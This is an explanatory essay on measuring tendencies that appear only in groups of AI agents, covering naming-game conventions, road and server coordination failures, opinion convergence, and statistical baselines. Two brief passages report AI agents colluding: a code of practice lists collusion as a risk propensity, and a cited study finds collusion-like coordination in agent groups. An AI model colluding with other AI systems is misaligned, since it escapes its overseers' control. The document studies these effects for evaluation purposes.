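# Measuring tendencies that AI models show only in groups

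## What it means for a group to have a tendency

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment. It reads a description of the situation, chooses an action, and usually reads the result before choosing again. Companies now run many agents side by side, where they share servers, hand work to one another, or act for different users who want the same scarce resource. A group like this can have tendencies of its own. For example, it may settle on the same one of two equally good options nearly every time, even though a single agent tested alone shows no preference.

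Evaluators mostly test one model with one user, and those tests may miss what a deployed group does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic models build a program to identify patients with sepsis, first as a single agent and then as a team of nine. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Single-agent scores did not predict which model would have the large gap.

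### The basic terms

An *instance*, or agent, is one running copy of a model, with its own prompt and memory. Fifty instances of one model are identical as software, but each has its own history. A *population* is the set of instances that act in the same environment, and a *run* is one complete history of a population.

Chance enters a run at several points: which agents meet, where each one starts, which word the model produces when several are likely. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, so a new seed gives a new history. (With a model hosted by its developer, the experimenter often controls only the simulator's share of the chance, so the same seed may not reproduce a run exactly.)

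The term *propensity* comes from the testing of single models. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce a worse one because it favours workers of a certain age or gender. A single success can be strong evidence of a capability, but measuring a propensity takes repeated trials because it concerns how often a system behaves in a certain way.

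The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, also lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. It includes "colluding" with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them among the propensities of a model, which is a little awkward because no instance can collude by itself.

### A probability with four arguments

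A *collective propensity* is the probability that a population of stated size, mix and setting produces a stated group outcome. With Y for the outcome:

θ(N, mix, framing, protocol) = the probability that a run with these settings ends in Y

The experimenter first has to define Y precisely enough that anyone could tell from a finished run whether it happened. Y could be "all agents use the same name", but "the agents coordinate badly" is too vague. If the outcome is a quantity, such as an average delay, the experimenter either picks a cut-off or reports the expected value, which depends on the same four arguments.

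N is the number of instances. The *population mix* is the share of each model, instruction or role among them. For example, adding a warning to twelve of the prompts in a group of fifty copies of one model with the same prompt changes the mix. *Framing* is the wording and layout used to present the environment to the agents. The *protocol* is the rest of the procedure: who interacts with whom and in what order, what each agent sees and remembers, how it is scored, and when the run stops. All of these can affect the group's behaviour. According to *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), for instance, the behaviour of such a population depends on the structure of the interactions as well as on the agents.

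A traffic experiment shows how leaving out an argument affects the number. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 instances of OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, which is 60 minutes for an even split and close to 100 on a road that almost everyone picks. They varied only the daily message to the drivers, which gave no report, yesterday's travel times, the name of the road that had been less crowded, or that name with a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to it. They ran each version ten times, using the same ten seeds. They called a run "frozen" if the split was very uneven, few agents switched, and the same road kept the majority.

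All ten runs with the warning froze, with about 96% of the agents on one road. None of the other thirty did.

The agents' tendency to freeze is meaningful only as a separate rate for each framing, measured for 50 agents of this model under this protocol. Pooling all the runs gives 10 out of 40, or 25%, but no message produced freezing a quarter of the time. The pooled rate depends on how many messages the experimenters wrote. One of the four was the warning, and adding a fifth, harmless message would have lowered the rate to 20%.

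### Granovetter's crowd

The idea that a group's behaviour can differ from what its members' dispositions would suggest is much older than language models. The standard example is a riot. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assigns each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins.

Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window before anyone else has rioted. There is now one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

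If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1 and the other 99 people stay the same, the first person still breaks a window. Everyone else sees one rioter but needs to see at least two before joining, so the riot ends there.

The share of the crowd rioting at the next step equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the current number of rioters. In the original crowd, each step therefore adds one rioter, while in the altered crowd the number stays at one after the first person riots.

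The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, 49.50 in one and 49.51 in the other, and an opinion poll would not distinguish them. Yet if Y is "everyone riots", θ is 1 for the first crowd and 0 for the second. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Both reports would be wrong about the people. The example also shows that when we measure groups of agents, "mix" has to mean the whole distribution of dispositions, not just the average.

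Real groups may be less fragile than the crowd in this example, whose members follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the group outcome less sensitive to such small changes, and so more predictable. Suppose that anyone who is just one rioter short of their threshold joins anyway with a 5% chance each round. The altered crowd has two people with threshold 2, so the chance that at least one of them joins in any round is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The riot gets past the gap with probability 64% within ten rounds and 95% within thirty, and then spreads through the whole crowd. The two crowds now behave much alike if they are observed for long enough, which is one reason to include the stopping rule in the protocol. Language models normally sample their answers with some randomness, so they resemble the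 noisy crowd more than the exact one, but experiments are needed to find out how fragile a given population is.

### How a tendency can be missing from every member

Some properties, such as a lack of variety, can belong only to a set of answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) described repetition within one model and similarity across different ones. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and the answers fell into just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputed the finding. It repeated the exercise on 12 topics, found more than two clusters on every one, and objected that the original study had no human answers for comparison, so nobody could say whether the similarity was high. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covered 23 models and 13 languages, plotted human answers to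 the same prompts and found that the model answers bunched together while the human ones spread out. Whatever the size of the effect, the instances had no contact with each other, and the property appears only when someone compares their answers.

Correlated choices can also produce this situation. The drivers in the road experiment sent each other no messages. They all read the same warning, and the reasons they gave mostly mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. It is sensible for one driver to avoid a road that everyone else is about to take, but when nearly all 50 drivers do so, the road stays almost empty. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road spent 95 minutes on a trip that would have taken 26 on the other. The road game also involves some history, because agents remember their own recent trips. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of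 increased capacity*, by the same team (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), describes a purer case. Nine instances of Claude Haiku 5.5 received identical prompts and made one last decision between two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. After a shared report that the larger server was working again, all nine chose it in all 24 repetitions, so three jobs failed while two places stood idle. Each instance is inclined to choose the larger server, but a lone agent that does so wastes nothing.

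Other tendencies arise through interaction and memory. Agents meet, remember what happened, and adjust, and these adjustments move the group toward an outcome that no fresh instance favoured. The main example is the naming game, described below, in which populations of agents with no initial preference can still come to favour one name. Each agent reacts to a record of past successes and failures, which does not exist until other agents have acted.

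An evaluator can find a tendency that comes from lack of variety or correlated choices by questioning instances separately, with the right prompts, and combining their answers. When the tendency comes from interaction, the evaluator has to run the agents together or work out which memories they would have acquired and supply those by hand.

### Rare behaviour is something else

Running many agents can also produce surprises that are easy to mistake for a group tendency. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing some harmful thing, and 30,000 copies work independently. The chance that none of them does it is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that it happens at least once. The expected number of occurrences is three. An evaluator who had tested a few hundred instances would probably have seen none.

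In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that at least one of many queries produces a behaviour. This is one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, where p is the probability that a given query produces the behaviour and can differ between queries. They estimate how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

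But the single instance does have this propensity, though it is small, and enough testing of one agent at a time would find it. A collective propensity in the sense used here can be close to 1 while the corresponding figure for an isolated agent is zero or meaningless. Nor does the behavior need to be rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues report in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that collusion-like coordination and conformity occurred frequently across repeated trials of their agent groups.

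The 95% figure also assumes that the copies act independently. If a shared input triggered the behaviour in either all 30,000 copies at once or none of them, the chance of seeing it at all would stay at 1 in 10,000.

### The rules of the naming game

Much of the evidence on collective propensities comes from the *naming game*, a task in which randomly paired agents each choose a name and score points if the names match. Researchers had long used it, in simulations and with human volunteers, to study how conventions form with nobody in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with three generations of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), each in the 70-billion-parameter version tuned to follow instructions. All four models date from 2023 and 2024. Their version goes like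 this:

1. The program picks two agents at random from a population of N, usually 24.
2. Each agent receives a list of W names, in a freshly shuffled order, and picks one without seeing the other's pick. The names are single letters, and W is usually 10 or 2.
3. If the picks match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both picks and the points. Only its last five meetings stay in memory.
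5. The program picks another pair.

Each agent starts with an empty memory. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and tells the agent to maximise its own points. It doesn't mention a population, so to an agent that has met five different partners, the history looks like five rounds with the same partner.

The scoring rewards agreement within each pair but adds no reward for agreement across the group. Two agents that pick at random from ten names match one time in ten and lose 35 points per meeting on average. With two names, random picking earns an average of 25 points. Once the whole population uses one name, every meeting earns 100. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-name version to study the effect of group size, N. It measures time in population rounds of N meetings each,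 so an agent takes part in two meetings per round on average. A run stops when all agents agree or after 1,000 rounds.

In the older mathematical version, agents update their memories by a fixed rule that treats all words alike. A speaker sends a word from its list to a hearer. If the hearer already has the word, both delete all their other words; if not, the hearer adds it. With language models, the model's own response to its memory replaces this rule, and that response may differ if the letters are swapped.

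This makes the game a good test. Suppose N = 24, the mix is all Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the framing uses the letters Q and M, the protocol is the one above, and Y is "the population settles on M". Neither letter earns more points. If the agents treated the two letters alike and every run reached agreement, θ would be one half.

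## Showing that single instances lack the tendency

To show that a tendency belongs to a group, an experimenter needs to measure both whether the group produces the outcome and what the same instances do without interaction. The second measurement, the *individual baseline*, is harder to get right because the experimenter has to show that something is absent, and because "without interaction" can mean several things.

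Flint Ashery and colleagues tested populations and single instances in the two-letter naming game. For each of the four models, they ran 40 populations of 24 agents, with Q and M as the letters. They also had single instances with an empty memory make a first choice, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models.

| Model | Fresh instances choosing M | p-value | Populations settling on M |
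|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 0.068 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 0.116 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 0.849 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 0.757 | 26 of 40 |

The p-value is the probability that an instance with no preference would give a split at least this uneven. Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a model as unbiased if its p-value was above 0.05, so all four passed.

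The group results are very strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude. Claude's populations split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win. The test that detects no bias in Claude's single instances therefore detects none in its groups either. The choice of letters also matters. All 40 Llama 3 populations settled on X when the options were X and Y, but with F and J they split 24 to 16, which could easily be chance.

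The game with ten letters, run 20 to 40 times per model, gave a less clear baseline. Fresh instances of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 clearly preferred some letters to others, so the lopsided results of their groups may have come from these individual preferences. When Llama 3 could choose from the whole alphabet, single instances mostly picked A, which is enough to explain why the groups settled on A.

### How the preference for M develops

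Flint Ashery and colleagues gave ready-made memories to single instances of Llama 3.1 and recorded each instance's next choice to find out where the groups' preference came from.

At the first meeting the memory is empty, and the instance picks M with probability 0.508.

At the second meeting, an instance's memory holds one of four records, since it and its partner could each have picked Q or M. The instance repeats the name 99.4% of the time after a match and switches to the name its partner used 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Averaged over the four records, the probability that it picks M is 0.487.

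At the third meeting there are eight likely records, and the average is 0.563. Comparing records that are mirror images of each other shows the cause. An agent that has failed twice, having switched to its partner's name after the first failure, switches to its latest partner's name with probability 0.848 if that name is M but only 0.451 if it is Q. An agent that treated the names alike would have the same probability in both cases. This pair of records accounts for nearly four-fifths of the tilt toward M at the third meeting. Most of the rest comes from agents that matched once and then failed with the same name, which give up Q 94% of the time and M 84%.

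The tilt towards M then grows, because agents meet partners who have also begun to favour M. Choosing M therefore produces more matches, and agents stick with whatever produced a match.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also describe the instance as neutral at the second meeting, with a p-value of 0.110. Their test treats the pooled answers as tosses of a single coin, and the p-value is consistent with about 4,000 answers, or 1,000 for each record. But the record almost completely determines the answer, so the average varies much less than it would with coin tosses. With 1,000 answers per record, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 under the coin model. The observed 0.487 is then about six standard errors below one half, so the instance probably does prefer Q at this stage. The model's exact probabilities, which the same team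 extracted, also put Q ahead in the second round of the game. The populations ended on M, so an evaluator who stopped after one remembered meeting would have predicted the wrong letter.

### Testing for the absence of a preference

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an instance is unbiased. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes it as a common mistake to conclude from a nonsignificant result that there is no effect. A small sample will often miss a real preference, while in a very large one even an effect too small to matter would count as significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, makes the second point about its own sample of more than eleven thousand paired trials. Under the usual rule, then, an experimenter who wants a model to pass as unbiased has a reason to collect less data. In the ten-letter game,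 Llama 2 passed on 4,500 samples, fewer than any other model had.

It is more informative to ask how large a preference the data leave open. For a share p in n independent samples, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.508 and n = 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.498 to 0.518. It includes both one half, which would mean no preference, and a preference of 1.5 points for M.

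An experimenter can use an *equivalence test* to decide whether an instance's preference is close enough to zero. No statistical procedure can confirm from a sample that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest preference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against a preference for M of at least that size and one against a preference for Q of at least that size. If both are significant, the experimenter may treat the instance as unbiased to within the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the margin.

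For Llama 3.1, the 90% interval runs from about 50.0% to 51.6%. The test passes with a margin of 2 points (the larger of the two p-values is about 0.008) but fails with a margin of 1 point (about 0.34). The experiment therefore supports the claim that fresh instances choose M between 48% and 52% of the time, but not the narrower claim of between 49% and 51%.

The experimenter can also report the tightest margin that would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For the four models in the naming game, that margin is 2.5 points for Llama 3, 1.6 for Llama 3.1, 1.0 for Claude and 0.9 for Llama 2. Reporting this margin avoids arguments over which margin to choose, but it supports a weaker conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such numbers "exclusion bounds" because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. It adds that effects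 below the bound could still build up when a process repeats many times, and a naming game is such a process.

Tight margins require many samples. When the true share is near one half, a 95% interval with a half-width of h takes about 0.96/h² samples, which is about 9,600 for a half-width of 1 point and 960,000 for 0.1 points. Passing the test is harder than getting a narrow interval, because the estimate also has to fall near the middle of the allowed range. Even an instance with no bias needs about 21,400 samples to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 point.

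### How small a preference is small enough

Whether 2 points is a reasonable margin depends on what the group does with a small preference.

Suppose the outcome were just a majority vote among fresh instances. With 25 voters, a preference for M of 1.2 percentage points would raise the chance of a majority for M from 50% to about 55%. With 2,500 voters, a preference of 0.13 points would have about the same effect. The preference needed for a given effect shrinks with the square root of the group's size. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a group a hundred times larger needs a baseline with a hundred times as many samples.

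A naming game can amplify a preference much more than a vote does, because early matches shape later choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues simulated the older mathematical version with 24 agents that had a built-in preference for one of two names, which they raised in steps of five points. They report that even a small preference inevitably led to agreement on that name. A margin of 2 points is therefore weak evidence that single instances lack the tendency. Someone could argue that the groups only amplified a slight initial preference for M, and cite Llama 3.1's 50.8%.

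Flint and colleagues used a much stricter standard in their follow-up, counting an instance as neutral only if its probabilities were within about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points of an even split (their criterion is a distance between probability distributions). Llama 3.1's 50.8% would have failed. GPT-4o passed with the words "White" and "African", but its populations still settled on "African" in 63% of runs at one group size and in all runs at a much larger one.

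Flint and colleagues could meet this standard because they did not have to sample. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a score for each possible next token. The prompt fixes the format of the answer, so the name always comes at a known position. They read the scores at that position, kept only those of the allowed names, and converted them into probabilities. They compared these probabilities with 1,000 sampled answers for each of 64 memories of Microsoft's Phi-4. Four of the 64 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three.

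A reading of this kind has no sampling error, but it holds only for the settings the experimenter used. One setting is the *temperature* T, which controls how random the output is. A token with score w has probability proportional to exp(w/T), so halving T doubles the log odds between two names. A preference of 50.4% at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.8% at 0.5, the temperature used in both naming-game studies. At zero, the model picks the favoured name every time. Developers of closed models may not reveal the scores, in which case an evaluator has to estimate the preference by sampling.

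Exact probabilities also show the main result more clearly. Flint Ashery and colleagues took the base version of Llama 3.1, which is not trained to follow instructions, and searched for two random six-character strings between which it was almost neutral. With an empty memory, the model picked the first string with probability 0.506. After one remembered meeting, that probability rose to 0.630, averaged over the four possible records. Even after matching on the second string, the model chose the second string again less than half the time, so the rise was not due to the model repeating successful choices.

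Some results avoid the margin problem, which arises only if single instances already prefer the option that their group adopts. Fresh instances of Llama 3 chose M 48.7% of the time, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 49.9%, so there was probably no initial preference for M to magnify, yet M won all 40 runs. Flint and colleagues found a clearer reversal in Llama 3.1. Its fresh instances preferred "straight" to "gay", but its populations settled on "gay". They also found models with nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his" whose groups went in opposite directions. Groups of Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B moved toward "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 moved toward "his", so a shared faint preference cannot explain both outcomes.

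### Which baseline is the right one

So far the baseline has mostly been an instance with an empty memory. That is the natural choice for testing whether agents start with a preference, but it covers only the first move, and nearly all moves in a naming game come later.

Testing an instance with a constructed memory gives a different result. The eight records behind the figure of 0.563 are the ones an agent would collect by meeting two partners who each chose by coin flip, if it repeated its name after a match and switched after a mismatch. So a lone Llama 3.1 instance should favour M by its third meeting, even if no other agent favours either letter. In that sense, the single instance has the tendency. It starts with no preference between the letters, but it habitually responds to them differently once it has interacted with any partner. The group adds feedback, because the partners have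 the same habits and their choices also shift towards M.

For this reason, "the agents are individually unbiased" is too loose. A claim that specifies the memory can be checked, such as "with an empty memory, the agents choose M between 48% and 52% of the time." In the two-letter game, researchers could test every baseline of this kind, since there are only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings. An average over these baselines would still depend on how often each memory occurs, which depends on the group.

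One dispute about the 2025 experiment is partly about baselines. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the description of the game and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most recognised a coordination game, and most answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg argue that models were trained on the literature on conventions, so a population that converges may just be reproducing what its members learned in training. They also object that the simulation keeps only the last matched word, which makes further matches on it more likely.

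In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they thought they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered that they were playing against one player. If agents locked in the first name that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would lock in different names and the population would never agree. They also note that the rule about matched words treats all words alike.

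The objection has some force against the finding that groups converge. Convergence is not very surprising, because an instance questioned alone already states half of the strategy that leads to it. The objection has much less force against the finding that groups converge on M, because the theory of coordination games gives no reason to prefer M over Q, and the strength and direction of the preference vary from model to model.

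### Solo controls

An experimenter can list the memories when there are two letters and five meetings, but not when agents write paragraphs to one another. Agents may also change over a long task for reasons unrelated to other agents, such as rereading their own earlier text. An empty-memory test does not detect such changes. A *solo control* is a run in which the same agents take the same number of steps but see only their own earlier output.

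In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to make this comparison. In each run, 25 agents discussed one of four political questions (abortion, climate policy, immigration, or whether politics should move left) for ten rounds. Each agent had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an assigned opinion, and the assigned opinions were balanced around neutral. All the agents in a run were instances of the same small open model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B). A separate model, Gemma-2-9B, rated the opinion in each text on a seven-point scale from −1 to +1.

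Fadel and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three models, four questions and three seeds. For each one, they generated the first round once and then continued it in four ways. In the solo version, agents saw only their own previous text. In the other three, they also saw other agents' texts, from all 24 in one version and from about six or seven in the two with sparser networks. Because all four versions start from identical texts, any difference between them must come from later rounds.

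The groups ended with less variance in their opinions than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. But the solo agents' average variance also fell substantially, from 0.573 to 0.324. The average reduction in variance per run was 44% for the solo agents, compared with 86% for groups in which everyone read everyone, and 70% and 82% for groups in the sparser networks.

A study without the solo runs would have seen the average variance in groups fall from 0.573 to about 0.113 and might have put the whole drop of 0.46 down to interaction. More than half of that amount, about 0.25, also disappeared when the agents never met. (The subtraction does not divide the causes neatly, since agents in a group might drift less on their own account, or more, than agents by themselves.)

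Opinions also moved in opposite directions in the solo control and the groups. Solo agents became more moderate, with their average distance from neutral falling from 0.70 to 0.60, while in groups it rose to 0.78. The groups were therefore not just speeding up the solo drift. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side.

Nearly all of the loss of variance in the solo runs happened between the first and second rounds, and the variance stayed almost flat after that. This looks more like an effect of the prompt than gradual drift. The first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion ("argue forcefully and make no concessions", for those strongly on one side), and later prompts left this out. Fadel and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop, but they did not run a version without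 the instruction. The comparison between group and solo runs still holds, because both lost the instruction at the same point. But the 44% figure may reflect this particular set of prompts more than how much language models drift when left alone.

The 108 comparisons also provide less evidence than 108 independent ones would, because each of the 36 solo runs serves as the reference for three group runs. One unusual solo run therefore affects three comparisons. Each combination has only one solo run, so it is unclear how much solo runs of the same agents differ by chance. That makes it hard to interpret the ten exceptions, in which the group kept at least as much variety as the solo agents. In four of them, the difference was within 0.04 of zero and could be noise.

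Errors in Gemma's labels are a smaller worry. Gemma gave the same label as a human reader for 62% of 1,473 texts and was within one step for 92.5%. It was least reliable for Qwen, the model with the smallest average gap between group and solo runs. When Fadel and colleagues used the opinions the agents themselves declared instead of Gemma's labels, the count was again 98 of 108.

### Changing where the group starts

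A solo control measures how much agents change when they are alone, but it doesn't identify the cause of the change. A group might agree because its members averaged their opinions, or because every instance returns to a firm opinion that the model already has. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) separates these two explanations by varying the starting point.

The experimenter starts several groups with different average opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, lets the agents in each group interact, and fits a line to the final averages plotted against the initial ones. If the agents average one another's opinions, a group that starts at 30 ends near 30 and a group that starts at 70 ends near 70, so the slope is close to 1. The slope is close to 0 if the agents move to the model's own opinion instead, because both groups then end in the same place.

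In-between slopes have a meaning too. Suppose an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of three things: its neighbours' current opinions (weight γ), the model's own prior opinion p (weight η), and the agent's initial opinion (the remaining weight, 1 − γ − η). If all agents have equal influence overall, the group's average m stops changing when

m = γm + ηp + (1 − γ − η)m₀

where m₀ is the initial average. Solving for m gives

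m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, with κ = η/(1 − γ)

The slope is 1 − κ, and the group's average shifts by κ(p − m₀), which Yang calls the bias. For example, if γ is 0.4 and η is 0.3, then κ is 0.5, and a group whose average starts at 80 ends at 40 when the model's prior is 0. The prior has 30% of the weight in each round but half the weight in the final result, because agents also pick it up from their neighbours.

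Yang ran the check on six claims with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the four debatable claims, on remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the slopes were near 1 and no group average shifted by more than 1.5 points. The other two claims, that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat, concern settled questions. On the vaccine claim, groups moved down by 28 points with Claude and 27 with GPT-5.5, but by only 6.5 with DeepSeek and 0.4 with Gemini. On the flat-Earth claim, the shifts were 46, 46, 18 and 0.2 points, in the same order. Gemini groups that started out agreeing that the Earth is flat still agreed at the end.

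The formula closely predicts how far Claude groups shifted on the flat-Earth claim. The slope was −0.07, so κ is about 1 and the group should move all the way to the prior. Claude rated the claim at about 2 when asked alone, and the groups started at about 48 on average, so the predicted shift is −46. The measured shift was −46.2.

Results like this one could also arise because an opinion near 0 is at the end of the scale, which can distort averages by itself. Yang added three facts whose answers are further from the ends: the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (71), of the human body that is water (60), and of the air that is oxygen (21). If groups that start at 15 rise to 71 and groups that start at 90 fall to it, the end of the scale cannot be responsible. Groups of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max converged in this way, with slopes of 0.00 or 0.01 on all three facts. Claude and GPT-5.5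 had slopes of 0.72 on body water and 0.10 or less on the other two facts. Gemini's slopes were all 0.89 or higher.

Yang used these results to reinterpret a 2023 study in which Chuang and colleagues attributed agreement among language-model agents to a built-in tendency toward accuracy. Some models do have this tendency on settled facts, but on debatable claims the agents simply averaged their views.

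The experiments are small, with six to ten agents per group and five runs for most of the claims, but only three for the facts with interior answers. Some slopes are very uncertain (GPT-5.5's 0.72 on body water has a standard deviation of 0.36). The margin problem also applies here. Yang labels a result an artifact of the model's prior when the 95% interval for the shift excludes zero, yet treats Claude on nuclear power (−0.7 ± 0.1) and DeepSeek on vaccines (−6.5 ± 1.8) as averaging, although both intervals exclude zero. Calling it averaging is sensible for Claude but debatable for DeepSeek, and a margin chosen in advance would have settled the question.

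A slope near 1 is also limited evidence on its own. Agents that ignore one another and never change their minds produce a slope of exactly 1, so the check should be paired with a measure of whether opinions moved closer together. A slope near 0 does not show that interaction did nothing, since only a solo control can show whether the agents would have reached the same position alone. Fadel and colleagues started every group balanced around neutral, so their data cannot give a slope. Averaging alone, however, would not have taken 21 of their groups to unanimous agreement at one end of the scale. Repeating the experiment with lopsided starting opinions would show whether those groups were moving toward the model's own position.

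Yang's two categories are not enough to explain one result from the naming game. In their work on committed minorities, Flint Ashery and colleagues started some Llama 3.1 populations with every agent remembering only Q. The populations switched to M even though no agent was pushing for it. Yang's test would attribute this switch to the model's prior, because the outcome didn't depend on the starting point. But a fresh instance of Llama 3.1 asked to choose between Q and M says M 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance, whereas Claude's prior about the flat Earth is visible when it is asked in private.

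## How the same individual choices give different group results

Knowing exactly how often an instance picks each option may not be enough to predict what a group will do, because the result also depends on whether the group's members tend to make the same choice at the same time.

The last decision in the server task from Ezaki and colleagues, described above, shows this with simple arithmetic. Call the larger server A (room for six jobs) and the smaller one B (room for two). The nine agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and have instructions to get their own job done. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group completes

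min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. If nobody waits, the possible results are:

| Agents choosing A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Many such groups could make seven-ninths (78%) of their choices for A and still get different results. If every group splits seven to two, every group completes 8 jobs. If each agent chooses A independently with probability 7/9, some groups send too many jobs to A and others too few, and the average is 7.37 jobs. If all the agents in a group make the same choice, seven groups in nine complete 6 jobs and the rest complete 2, so the average is 5.11. Questioning the agents one at a time would give the same 78% in all three cases.

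When agents choose independently, the highest average they can reach is 7.40, which happens when each chooses A with probability 0.74. Even then, only about 54% of groups complete all eight jobs. To complete all eight every time, the agents would need different roles or some way to react to one another.

### The same prompts in different groups

Ezaki and colleagues tested five models on this last decision, after a shared record had shown that A was working again. None reached 7.40. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A and completed about six jobs per group. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards the smaller server and completed 4.88.

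They then ran a test that changed only how prompts were distributed among groups. They drew 24 random numbers between 0 and 1 and put one in each agent's prompt, in a field named "private_draw", without saying what it was for. In the common-number version, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and each of the 24 groups had a different one. In the distinct-number version, the nine agents in a group had nine different numbers, and each number appeared in nine groups. Both versions therefore used the same 216 prompts. No agent knew whether the others had the same number. A third version included no number.

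| Model | Choices of A out of 216 (none / common / distinct) | Jobs completed per group (none / common / distinct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 / 160 / 158 | 6.00 / 5.12 / 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 / 142 / 144 | 5.04 / 5.50 / 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 216 / 216 / 212 | 6.00 / 6.00 / 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 / 216 / 216 | 6.00 / 6.00 / 6.00 |

With a number in the prompt, Sol chose A about 74% of the time, which is the best possible rate for independent agents. But groups whose agents all got the same number completed fewer jobs than groups with no number. Every agent chose A in 17 of the 24 same-number groups, and at most two agents did in the other seven. If the agents had chosen independently at the 74% rate, fewer than two of the 24 groups would have had every agent choose A. When each agent got a different number, every agent chose A in only one group, and nine groups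 completed all eight jobs.

An earlier test of Sol suggests how this happened. When each agent had its own number, none of the 150 with a number below 0.7 chose B, but 44 of the 66 with a higher number did. A shared number puts the whole group on the same side of this rough threshold, while separate numbers usually split the group.

Gemini chose A a third of the time without a number and two-thirds of the time with either a common or a distinct number, which is much closer to the best rate. This change barely helped groups with a common number, but 13 of the 24 groups with distinct numbers completed all eight jobs.

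The gap between the two versions was 2.12 jobs for Sol (95% interval 1.50 to 2.79) and 1.75 for Gemini (1.08 to 2.46). Both intervals treat the 24 numbers as fixed. A different draw of those numbers could have put more or fewer groups above Sol's threshold, which would change the gap.

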